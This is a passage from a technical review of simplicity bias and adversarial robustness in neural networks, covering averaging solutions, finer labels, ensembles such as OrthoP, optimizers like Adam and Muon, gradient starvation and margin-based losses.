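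They prove that ordinary gradient descent finds the averaging solution. The network has one hidden layer with fixed output weights, and training adjusts the input weights and offsets under the logistic loss, starting from very small values. With high probability, after enough steps:

- Accuracy on unperturbed inputs is almost perfect.
- The weights of every unit come close to a multiple of the sum of the centres in one class.
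- Robust accuracy is almost zero at a budget of order √(d/k), although some network of the same general kind is robust up to a budget of order √d.

The result holds from roughly 1/η steps, where η is the step size, up to a number that grows almost exponentially in √k. It therefore describes the network during training, whereas the theorem of Vardi and colleagues on similar data describes the solutions that training approaches in the limit. The result requires demanding assumptions. The dimension has to grow at least as fast as k^10, which is 10 billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. In experiments with 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, networks learned the averages anyway. They also did so when trained on 50,000 examples, but the effect depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

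Li and colleagues describe averaging as a form of simplicity bias because the resulting boundary is nearly linear. It differs from the extreme simplicity bias on LMS-5, where the network has a small margin because it ignores 49 features. The averaging network has a small margin because it mixes all of its features together, so a randomisation test for ignored features would not detect the problem.

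Li and colleagues tested adversarial training by using PGD on the same data with a wider network (a width parameter of 50 instead of 5). They tried ℓ2 budgets of 20 and 40 and found the best robustness at 40. The averaging solution withstands perturbations of only about 17.5 at the centres, so both budgets are large enough to make it fail on typical examples. The larger budget is almost exactly half the distance between two centres.

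With a budget of 40, the units moved towards separate clusters, and robust accuracy improved substantially. The units still separated less completely than in networks trained with more detailed labels, which were also slightly more robust.

The contrast with AdvMS-(5,7) probably comes from what the network has to learn. On the cluster data, it already responds to every centre after ordinary training, and detecting each centre takes only one unit. Adversarial training has to separate directions that the network already uses. On AdvMS-(5,7), it has to find thresholds on coordinates that the network does not use. Both classes average zero on those coordinates, so they carry no linear signal.

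### More detailed labels

Finer labels worked better than adversarial training on the cluster data, and they require no attack during training. Li and colleagues labelled each input with its cluster instead of as positive or negative, and trained a network to choose among all k clusters. To recover a two-class answer, they added the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations up to a constant multiple of √d, which is the best possible order.

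The labels alone don't force this outcome. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which each unit mixes its own centre with all the others in its class. It classifies the clusters almost perfectly, but an attack of order √(d/k) still defeats it. Gradient descent avoids this mixture when it trains on the finer labels, because with ten separate outputs to learn, one centre per unit is the simplest solution that works. So the preference for simple solutions helps robustness here.

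The benefit also appeared on real images. Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet18 (a standard image classifier) with two labels and another with the original ten, then converted the second network's outputs to the same two classes. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets. These experiments don't establish that averaging caused the improvement, because ten labels also carry more information about each image and might improve the network in other ways.

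Finer labels might help with simplicity bias, depending on what they distinguish. On MNIST-CIFAR, labelling the digit or the photograph separately gives the same two groups as before, so the network could still use the digit for everything. On LMS-5, labelling each example by its slab on some coordinate would force the network to learn that coordinate. But whoever writes such labels must already know which complex features exist, and could then remove the simple feature instead.

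### Features that disappear under adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make a network drop features it would otherwise represent. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in a small model that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Such a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap interferes little with reconstruction when only a few features are active at a time.

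In the main experiment, 30 features had a high amplitude (up to 6) and 70 had a low one (up to 0.2). Each was active between 10% and 22% of the time, depending on the run. Elimadi trained one model on clean inputs and another on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial ones, each for 150,000 steps. The attack took a single gradient step with an ℓ2 budget equal to a tenth of the average input length.

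In every run, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features. The ordinary model dropped none when features were active 10% or 12% of the time. In a separate experiment where all 100 features had the same amplitude, adversarial training still made the model drop more of them, mostly those whose directions overlapped more harmfully with the others.

The size of the attack budget largely explains the clean split. The budget is a tenth of the input's length, which comes mostly from active high-amplitude features, so it is roughly 0.9 even in the runs with the fewest active features. A low-amplitude feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker has several times the budget needed to erase one or create a false one. An active high-amplitude feature exceeds 5 and stays clearly visible under attack. Reconstructing the low-amplitude features would therefore expose the model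 to large errors with almost no benefit.

If the same rule held on AdvMS-(5,7), adversarial training would have discarded the 5-slabs, whose half-gap is 0.05, and kept the 7-slabs, whose half-gap is 0.15. The networks did the reverse. The experiments differ in that Elimadi's model reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, and its amplitudes differ by a factor of 30, while the half-gaps in AdvMS-(5,7) differ by a factor of 3. Most importantly, the robust features in Elimadi's model are no harder to learn than the fragile ones. Adversarial training seems to favor robust features among those the network can easily learn, but to be much less able to make it learn difficult ones.

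To separate the two influences, one could repeat the AdvMS-(5,7) experiment with ten fragile 5-slabs and ten robust 5-slabs, making all the features equally simple. If the networks then relied mainly on the robust ones, they probably did not use the 7-slabs in the original experiment because those were more complex. The randomisation tests would still be necessary, because a change in what a network represents doesn't show how it computes its answers. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in matched networks trained from a shared starting point with and without adversarial examples, simpler representations and smaller circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) do not always occur together.

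## Trying to widen the margin with ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, called members, trained on the same task. On AdvMS-(5,7), adversarial training widened the margin by making one network use several 5-slab coordinates. An ensemble could also widen the margin if each member used a different 5-slab coordinate.

### The margin of ten members

Suppose each of ten members uses one coordinate with a half-gap of 0.1 and outputs the signed distance to the nearest threshold on it. If all ten use the same coordinate, their average output equals each member's output, so the ensemble's margin is still 0.1.

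If each member uses a different coordinate, the average has the same boundary as the sum of signed distances described earlier, so the ℓ2 margin is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. A majority vote is again easier to attack, because a perturbation of only 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, forces a tie. Averaging the members' probabilities can have nearly the same effect as a vote, because a very confident member's probability stays near 0 or 1 until the input has almost reached the threshold.

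Using different coordinates doesn't guarantee a gain:

| Ten members | ℓ2 margin of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate | 0.10 |
| Different coordinates, majority vote | 0.22 |
| Different coordinates, scores averaged | 0.32 |
| As above, but one member's scores are ten times larger | 0.18 |
| Scores averaged, but nine coordinates have a half-gap of 0.01 | 0.06 |

In the last case, the ensemble is easier to fool than its best member because the nine fragile members add to the slope of the average but contribute little to the score. Doubling the margin takes four times as many members, and reaching 0.71, the best possible margin on LMS-5, would take one member for each of the 50 coordinates. Ensembling again gives no gain in ℓ∞ on unrotated data.

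### Networks that differ only by chance

Members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. On LMS-5 they all use the same feature, and Shah and colleagues report that such ensembles still ignore every slab. Averaging can cancel small errors in where the members place the threshold, which might raise the margin from 0.07 to 0.1, but no further. Mixing architectures probably wouldn't help either, since fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the same coordinate.

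Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets, using training sets small enough for individual networks to overfit. The first was MS-5, where all 50 coordinates are equally simple. Single networks with two hidden layers of 100 units classified about 75% of test examples correctly. Ensembles of five raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and ensembles of ten by about 20.

These gains are almost exactly what independent errors would produce. If five voters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. With ten voters and ties broken at random, it is right 95% of the time. The networks in an ensemble therefore seem to have learned mostly different coordinates. Shah and colleagues also found this when they checked which coordinates each network used. Ten networks that each picked one of the 50 coordinates at random would cover about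 nine different ones.

The second dataset was noisy LMS-7, with 50% noise on the linear coordinate instead of the 10% used for single networks. Individual networks again reached 75% accuracy, and ensembles of three, five and ten did no better because every member misclassified the same examples. With this much noise, a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate can reach at most 75%, so no ensemble of such classifiers could exceed that.

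Both experiments measured only test accuracy, so their implications for the margin are inferred from which coordinates the members used. The MS-5 ensembles still misclassified about one example in 20, so the ideal figure of 0.32 doesn't apply to them. A direct test would train the members on enough data to classify everything correctly, then attack their average.

Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. The results on synthetic data are consistent with this, but they don't show whether it holds for photographs.

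### Removing what the first network used

If chance doesn't make the members differ, the training procedure has to. Morwani and colleagues propose a method called OrthoP, which hides the first network's features from the second:

1. Train a network as usual.
2. Find the few input directions that determine its answers. When training changes the weights substantially, these are the top singular directions of the first weight matrix, meaning the input directions that the matrix amplifies most. When the weights barely move, a separate optimisation finds them.
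3. Remove the part of every input that lies along those directions.
4. Train a second network on what remains, and average the two networks' scores.

OrthoP should suit LMS-5 well. The first network trained on LMS-5 responds to a single direction, even after the random rotation, so the projection would remove the linear coordinate and leave all 49 slabs intact. The second network would then have to learn at least one slab. If the members' scores are equally steep, an ensemble of two would have a margin of about 0.14, and an ensemble of ten could reach 0.32.

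Morwani and colleagues tested the method on image features rather than pixels. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 to convert each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained networks with one hidden layer on those numbers. On ImageNet, a second network trained independently repeated about 93% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 88% for a second network trained by OrthoP. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97% and 85%. The projection made the networks more different, but they still shared most of their errors.

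On MNIST-CIFAR, the second network was nearly as accurate as the first, at 99.0% compared with 99.7%. The correlation between their scores within each class was 0.79, compared with nearly 1 for independently trained networks. This doesn't prove that the second network used the photographs, because the remaining directions may still have contained traces of the digit.

OrthoP takes little compute in this setting because the ResNet-50 stays fixed and each additional member only requires training a small network for 20,000 steps (100,000 on ImageNet). Each run depends on what the previous network learned, so the members can't be trained in parallel.

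### Penalising aligned gradients

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney and colleagues train all the members at the same time and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input. A network's input gradient, ∇f(x), points in the direction in which a small change to x raises its score fastest. In simplified form, the training objective for members f_1 to f_n is

Σ_i loss(f_i) + λ · Σ_{i<j} average over x of ∇f_i(x)·∇f_j(x)

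The second sum is large when pairs of gradients point the same way, and λ sets how much this matters.

The penalty relates directly to the margin. If the n members' gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the slope of the average score is 1/√n times the slope of each member's score. This gives the factor of √10 in the calculation for ten members.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on their four-image collages, training between 8 and 96 fully connected networks on the raw pixels. For each of the four test sets, they reported the accuracy of the best single network, chosen using the test results. They present this as an upper bound on what better selection could achieve. But choosing one network doesn't widen the margin. On LMS-5, a member that used a single slab would have a margin of 0.1, the same as one that used the linear coordinate. They also combined the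 members on two collections of real images. This improved accuracy on BAR, where the training images are biased, but helped little or not at all on PACS, where the test images come in an unfamiliar visual style.

Training many small networks together takes modest computing power. Teney and colleagues trained 96 on a laptop's graphics processor, with all the networks sharing each batch of data. They lacked the resources to try complete networks the size of a ResNet.

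They had first tried training the networks one after another, but could not match the parallel version "despite much effort". On the collages, each new network used another pixel of the MNIST digit, never a different part of the image. The same could happen with OrthoP on raw pixels, since a digit remains readable after a few directions are removed. Such an ensemble might still have a wider ℓ2 margin than one network, because an attacker would have to change more pixels, but like the single network, it would not use the photographs.

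Members can also satisfy the gradient penalty without learning anything new. Suppose x₁ is the linear coordinate and x₂ is zero in all the data. The scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have gradients at right angles, but they are equal on every real example. Their average is x₁, which has a margin of 0.1, while each member has a margin of about 0.07. A follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding*, addresses this kind of problem by constraining the learned features to the range of realistic inputs.

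### Projecting training away from earlier directions

Yunis also removes directions that earlier networks used, but does so in nearly every layer. The method is called projected gradient descent, like the attack in the previous section, although here the projection applies to the network's weights. It works in rounds:

1. Train a network to convergence.
2. For each weight matrix except the last, find the three input-side singular directions with the largest singular values, and add them to a growing list V.
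3. Start again from fresh weights. At every step, remove the listed directions from both the gradient and the weights. For a gradient G, this means replacing it with G(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.
4. Repeat, adding three directions per layer each time.

Yunis ran 50 rounds on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer network whose hidden layers had 256 units. In early rounds, the first layer's top two singular directions looked like digit detectors and responded little to the photographs. Later networks detected finer and finer strokes in the digits. Eventually the projections had removed so much of the digit signal that the networks began using the photographs.

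The swap test results changed in the same way. Networks from early rounds relied entirely on the digits. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 70% error, while swapping the digits added little to the networks' ordinary error. That ordinary error was higher than in early rounds because the photographs are harder to classify. A linear probe trained on the middle layers of five networks recovered the photograph's class with 69.3% accuracy for late rounds, up from 65.1% for early ones.

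The structure of the weight matrices was essential. When Yunis flattened the gradients and singular directions into long vectors before projecting, the networks did not learn the photographs. A likely reason is that two vectors with so many entries can be at right angles without differing in any useful way.

The method takes a lot of computation. Yunis typically trained each round for 2,000 passes through the data, so 50 rounds take up to 100,000 passes. The number of rounds is also limited, since a layer with 256 inputs has no directions left after 85 rounds.

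Yunis's criticisms of OrthoP and the gradient penalty are not entirely accurate. One of OrthoP's two versions does use singular directions, so its main difference from Yunis's method is that it projects only the input. Teney and colleagues' collage experiments used the gradient penalty with raw pixels, although Yunis says that it fails without a pretrained model.

### Why the projection did not scale

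Yunis next tried the projection on ResNet-18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, with ten rounds of 50 passes each. To measure how much the members had learned between them, Yunis trained a linear classifier on their combined internal features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten trained independently | 29.8% |
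| Ten trained with the projection | 30.4% |
| Ten trained with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The projection made almost no difference compared with independent training. Yunis's explanation is that orthogonal weights can encode the same information. For example, a network can learn the same features in a different order and undo the reordering in the next layer. Consistent with this, the internal representations of the projected networks were about as similar to one another as those of independently trained networks.

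The last row replaces the projection with a direct penalty on this similarity. The measure, CKA, compares how two networks position the examples in a batch relative to each other, so reordering units doesn't affect it. For each batch, the penalty compares the new network with one randomly chosen earlier member, so every training step also requires running that member.

The penalty did not help with language models. On text from a different source, the ensemble's average loss was 7.69, compared with 7.68 for independently trained models. The members' representations had become less similar, but the gradients of the loss with respect to those representations had not, which suggests that the models still computed nearly the same function. Such internal differences would not widen a margin, which depends on how the output responds to the input.

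### Random noise is a weak attack

Morwani and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the 2,048 features from the ResNet-50. As the noise grew, an ensemble trained with OrthoP stayed much more accurate than one whose members were trained independently, and about as accurate as one trained with the gradient penalty. This is encouraging, but it gives much less information about the margin than an adversarial attack would.

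Random noise spreads over every direction, so only a small part of it points towards the boundary. For example, a network might use only the linear coordinate of LMS-5, with its threshold at zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of the 50 coordinates has a typical length of 0.35, more than three times the margin. But it usually moves the linear coordinate by only about 0.05, so it changes the answer for roughly one example in 2,000. An adversarial perturbation of the same length, entirely along the linear coordinate, can change the answer for 28% of examples. With 2,048 features, the noise is about 45 times as long as its typical component in any one direction.

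If the boundary is flat, tolerating more noise means that examples lie farther from it on the whole. But noise tests measure average behaviour, while the margin depends on the example closest to the boundary. Noise tests can also miss a small region of the wrong class near an example, which an attack might find.

The noise was also added to features instead of pixels. A small change to the pixels can cause a large change in a ResNet-50's features, so a wide margin in feature space doesn't guarantee a wide margin in pixel space. Since all the ensemble members share the same ResNet-50, one pixel perturbation could also disturb several of their features at once, even if the members use orthogonal features.

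### Ensembles under attack

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained ensembles with a penalty on aligned gradients similar to that of Teney and colleagues. They found that the penalty made ensembles more robust to transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Such attacks succeed less often when the ensemble's members share fewer weaknesses.

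An ensemble that resists transfer attacks may still have a small margin, because a perturbation designed for the ensemble itself might be much smaller than any transferred from another model. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced a score for how much the members' gradients disagree, and found that it correlated with robustness across the ensembles tested. This supports the geometric argument, but robustness to particular attacks is only an upper bound on robustness to the worst one.

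Gradients that disagree at the data points may still line up a short distance away, where the attack ends up. *LOTOS* (2024) describes 2021 work arguing that the gradients must also change slowly as the input moves. A training method that combined both aims outperformed earlier ones.

LMS-5 would allow a much sharper test. An experimenter could train ten networks on it with OrthoP, confirm by randomisation that they use different coordinates, rescale their scores to have similar slopes, and attack the average. The margin should be about 0.32 if each member uses one coordinate, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary ensemble. If it stayed near 0.1 despite the different coordinates, the likely cause would be the members' responses in the empty space between slabs.

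## Changing the optimizer, the loss or the starting point

Ensembles require several networks and some way of keeping them different. Training one network that uses more of its features would take less computation. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the loss, or the initial weights.

Most of these studies measured accuracy on shifted data, where the simple feature no longer matches the label as it did in training, and few measured a margin. High accuracy on shifted data shows that a network can classify without the simple feature, but it doesn't show that the network's boundary is far from the data. Accuracy on shifted data can even conflict with a wide margin. A network that uses both halves of MNIST-CIFAR may have a wide margin and still be wrong whenever the digit contradicts the photograph. Ignoring the digit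 would correct those errors but lose any distance that the digit could have added to the margin.

### Updates that ignore the size of the gradient

Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient. A weight with a small but consistent gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Without averaging over past steps, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

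Vasudeva and colleagues studied whether this weakens simplicity bias. Their Gaussian clusters have the same layout as the LSN data. In one example, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the two positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The cluster positions make the best boundary pass through the origin. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed output weights and no offsets.

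For unlimited data and a loss of −y·f(x), Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient flow turns every unit towards the first axis, which gives the straight boundary x₁ = 0. Sign descent from small starting weights has a different outcome. Units with negative output weights point along (−1, 0), but those with positive output weights split between (1, 1) and (1, −1). The resulting boundary is

3x₁ + |x₂| = 0

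The difference comes from a weak push on the second coordinate. A positive-output unit that leans slightly upwards responds a little more to the upper cluster than to the lower one, so its gradient includes a small upward component. Under gradient flow, the much larger component along the first axis outweighs it, whereas sign descent gives both components the same step size.

Because the clusters overlap, the distance from the nearest cluster centre stands in for the margin here:

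| Boundary | Distance to the nearest centre |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, x₁ = 0 | 0.225 |
| Straight line with an offset, x₁ = −0.075 | 0.300 |
| Sign descent, 3x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 0.308 |
| Best possible, 2x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 0.335 |

Sign descent gains about three-quarters of the distance that gradient flow misses. But a straight line with an offset can also achieve most of that gain.

The sign-descent theorem covers only heavily overlapping clusters. For clusters with these proportions, its conditions imply that the straight boundary misclassifies at least 8% of examples. Simulations with tighter clusters and Adam itself gave the same three directions. The optimizers differ less when each cluster shrinks to a single point, the case closest to data with a real margin. Another of the paper's theorems implies that gradient descent then leaves about 15% of units tilted off the first axis, compared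 with about 30% for sign descent and Adam. The gains in test accuracy were also small, at 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

### What Adam changed on images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues put a small coloured patch in the corner of MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. At test time they swapped the colours. A two-layer network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of these images correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network on 84%.

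The paper's only plot of margins comes from this experiment, and it shows generally larger margins for the Adam network's training examples. The paper doesn't define the margin it plots, but it is probably the output margin, y·f(x), because the paper describes no attack for measuring distances to the boundary. If the plot shows raw values of y·f(x), Adam's cannot be larger on every example, because both networks stopped training at the same average loss, 0.005. Larger values on most examples must come with smaller values on a few. The plot is therefore weak evidence about the distance to the boundary, and the examples with the lowest values may matter most for the margin.

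On the version of MNIST-CIFAR where the digit matches the label in 95% of training images, Vasudeva and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy. They divided the test images into four groups by class and by whether the digit agreed with the photograph, and reported the accuracy on the worst group. For a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Accuracy on the worst group | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
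| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Original images, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam helped, but the network it trained still followed the digit on about 86% of the worst group's images. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy to 84.7%, so the network's internal features contained more information about the photographs than its original last layer used. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with SGD and 0.2% with Adam. We have little reason to expect better results on the original dataset, where the digit always matches the label.

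The same comparison on four established benchmarks gave mixed results. On two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam raised worst-group accuracy over SGD by 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. On two text benchmarks, the gains were 13 and 26 points. Average accuracy on the second text benchmark also rose, from 73% to 84%, so SGD may have trained that model badly.

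The last experiment used 50 binary inputs. A complex rule on eight of them determined the label, and a ninth input matched the label 90% of the time. SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy, about what the ninth input alone would give, and Adam reached 97.9%. None of these experiments measured how the networks performed under adversarial attack.

### Why Adam may not help on slabs

Shah and colleagues found that Adam and RMSProp, two optimizers that divide each gradient by its recent size, did no better than SGD on their slab data.

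One possible reason is the random rotation of the slab data, though this is an inference from how the optimizers work, not an experimental result. Gradient descent's update rule does not depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the data only rotates its path, provided that the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Adam rescales each input weight separately, so its path does depend on the axes. In the Gaussian data, the second feature has its own axis, so Adam can enlarge that feature's small gradient without affecting the first feature.

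After rotation, the linear feature of LMS-5 contributes to all 50 input numbers, and its gradient is larger than the slabs' on nearly all of them, so most of the 50 gradient signs match those of the linear feature. The update has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the linear direction. The remainder depends on the rotation and is almost unrelated to the slabs. Adam therefore loses its main advantage. Training the same network with Adam on LMS-5 with and without the rotation would test this directly.

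Rotation probably isn't the whole explanation, because Adam also failed on a two-dimensional problem, described below, that had no random rotation. Another difference is that in most of the experiments where Adam helped, the simple feature sometimes predicts the wrong label, whereas the linear coordinate of LMS-5 never does. The exception is the patched MNIST data, where the colour always predicts the correct label in training and Adam still helped.

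### Muon and the effect of batch size

Muon is a newer optimizer popular for training language models. It breaks the gradient of each weight matrix into directions with different strengths (the singular values) and sets all the strengths to about 1. Rotating the inputs rotates these directions but leaves their strengths unchanged. Muon should therefore behave the same on rotated and unrotated slabs, which would make it a useful comparison with Adam. But it would also enlarge directions that contain only sampling noise, so it might not learn the slabs.

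*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the order in which optimizers learn features. In linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, then weaker ones, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. To test whether this difference also appears in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit. A convolutional network could then use the handwriting, the pixel, or both.

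SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer than Muon, which started to use the pixel early. SGD therefore did better on images without the pixel when the pixel had been moderately bright in training. Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough to replace the handwriting as the dominant feature. Which optimizer did better depended on which feature was stronger in the data, and the stronger feature need not be the one with the fewest linear pieces.

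Dragutinović and colleagues count Muon's use of the pixel as a disadvantage, because the pixel may be absent from other data. But using both features could increase the margin, since an attacker may then have to change both. Their experiments measured accuracy on altered images, not margins or accuracy under attack, so this remains untested.

Small batches can undo the effect. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, analysed updates that use a noisy estimate of the gradient from a few examples. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 0.1 and another has a gradient of 0.01. Without noise, a sign-based rule gives both a step of 1. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps are about 0.08 and 0.008. The steps again differ tenfold, so the stronger feature grows faster.

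Jacobs and Burkholz proved this for linear networks and found that greater depth makes the order of learning more pronounced. They also trained image and language models with Muon at several batch sizes. Smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, so fewer directions dominated. In a language model with 162 million parameters, the total effective rank rose by just 0.6% when the batch size quadrupled. They did not measure margins or robustness. Vasudeva and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Adam, which learned a straighter boundary on the Gaussian clusters with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

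Tests of Adam or Muon on slab data should therefore include full-batch runs, which take little compute with 50,000 examples of 50 numbers each. A failure seen only in small-batch runs could come from minibatch noise rather than the optimizer.

### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss offers another explanation for why a network stops at its first good feature. When it updates the weights, an example with correct-class score m has an influence proportional to

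1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score has size 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007 at a score of 5, which is 75 times smaller. If the linear coordinate alone brings every example to a score of 5, the gradients that could improve the network's response to the slabs shrink by the same factor. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed this effect and proposed a change to the loss.

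Their main illustration uses a network with 500 hidden units and two-moon data (two interlocking crescents of points). When the crescents overlap horizontally, no straight line separates them, and the network learns a curved boundary with room on both sides. When a slight shift opens a narrow gap between the crescents, a nearly straight boundary can separate them, and the network learns that boundary, which passes very close to the points.

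None of the usual remedies that Pezeshki and colleagues tried made the network learn the curved boundary. They trained for longer, switched to Adam, and changed the architecture and the coordinate system. They also tried weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling the activity of each layer).

Pezeshki and colleagues' theory covers very wide networks whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights. Here a "feature" is a direction in the space of the network's gradients, and its strength measures how much the outputs change when the weights move along it. Starvation occurs if making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to another. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the same examples contain both.

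The theory is better at explaining why the second feature stays unlearned than why a particular feature is learned first. It also doesn't explain why networks trained on noisy LMS-7 apparently memorised the noisy examples, whose gradients should have stayed large, instead of learning the slabs.

### A penalty on large scores

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues derived, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the scores themselves:

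Σ log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + (λ/2)·Σ f(x)²

With λ = 0.01, the loss on an example is lowest at a correct-class score of about 3.4. Above that, the penalty pulls the score down, so a dominant feature can no longer push scores up without limit. In the linearised theory, each example's influence on training also becomes independent of the others. On the two-moon data, the penalty produced a curved boundary with a visibly wider margin in input space.

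The penalty alone doesn't force a network to use more features. On LMS-5, a network could use the linear coordinate to produce a score that rises steeply from −3.4 to 3.4 between x₁ = −0.1 and x₁ = 0.1 and stays flat beyond. Two ReLU units with offsets are enough to produce this score. Every example then has the ideal score, but the boundary is still at x₁ = 0 and the margin is still 0.1. It would take an experiment to find out whether gradient descent finds this solution or one that uses the slabs. The two-moon result is encouraging, but it involves two dimensions, while LMS-5 has 50.

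Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the method on photographs. They used PGD attacks to estimate how far each image was from the boundary of a network that told cats from dogs, and the distances were considerably larger when the network was trained with the penalty. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy under an attack of size 0.05 rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%.

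These are among the few results in this area that concern margins directly, but they come from a single attack, so they give only upper bounds on robustness. The 30.1% for ordinary training is suspiciously high. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ordinary networks typically fall to 0% accuracy at smaller budgets, so the attack was either weak or limited in a different norm. A stronger attack might remove much of the apparent gain.

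Their other tests measured accuracy on shifted data. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit usually matches the label in training and usually contradicts it in testing. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still used colour. On blank coloured images, it followed the colour as consistently as an ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. A wide margin requires this kind of method, which adds features without removing any.

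On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune. For Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the shifted test data, which would not be available to someone facing an unknown shift.

### Whether the loss stops too early or never stops

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that cross-entropy (the logistic loss and its version for many classes) keeps rewarding larger scores indefinitely, and that training with it approaches a solution that relies on the wrong feature. In the starvation account, the problem is instead that gradients fade before the network has learned every useful feature.

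Their example is a linear classifier with 300 inputs. The first input, which they call the shortcut, matches the label in 90% of training examples. The second always equals the label but is a tenth as large as the first, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes, until the loss was about one in a billion. On test data where the shortcut usually contradicted the label, accuracy was below 40%, although the classifier could have been perfect by using only the second input.

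Soudry and colleagues proved that training approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. The second input needs a weight of 1 to do this. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, but gets about 100 examples wrong. The classifier can correct these by fitting their noise, and its total weight may still be smaller than if it used the second input. Puli and colleagues proved that the classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the second input if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut is wrong on few examples. This can happen even with more examples than weights, and weight decay did not prevent it in their experiments.

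They propose losses that fall until the score reaches a threshold and then rise again, which pushes all examples towards the same score. In their linear task, if there are more examples than inputs, a classifier that gives every training example exactly the same score must use only the second input. The proof does not extend to nonlinear networks, which can give equal scores using the simple feature alone, as in the LMS-5 example with the steep rise.

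The two explanations lead to nearly the same remedy, since spectral decoupling also makes the loss rise beyond a certain score. They differ on what unlimited training would do. If fading gradients are the only problem, a long enough run might still learn the missing feature, but it won't if the solution that training converges to favours the shortcut. The linear task supports Puli and colleagues, though a linear classifier cannot show what happens to features that need several thresholds.

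For a linear classifier without an offset, the solution with the smallest weights has the widest ℓ2 input margin on the training set. In the example from Puli and colleagues, that solution relies on the shortcut, and its margin is wider than 1. A classifier that uses only the second input puts every example at a distance of exactly 1 from the boundary. The proposed losses would therefore make the classifier more accurate on shifted data but narrow its input margin. Puli and colleagues equalise output margins, and the improvements they report on several image and language tasks are all in shifted-data accuracy.

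### Raising the input margin directly

The simplest of the losses that include an estimate of the input margin divides the gap between the two highest scores by the slope of that gap:

(score of the correct class − score of the best rival) / ‖slope of the difference‖

This margin estimate is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for others. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues introduced a loss that penalises every example whose estimated margin is below a target. To save computation, their method treats the slope in the estimate as fixed when it updates the weights. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) instead searches for the nearest boundary point, calculates how each weight affects the distance to it, and gives the most weight to the examples closest to the boundary.

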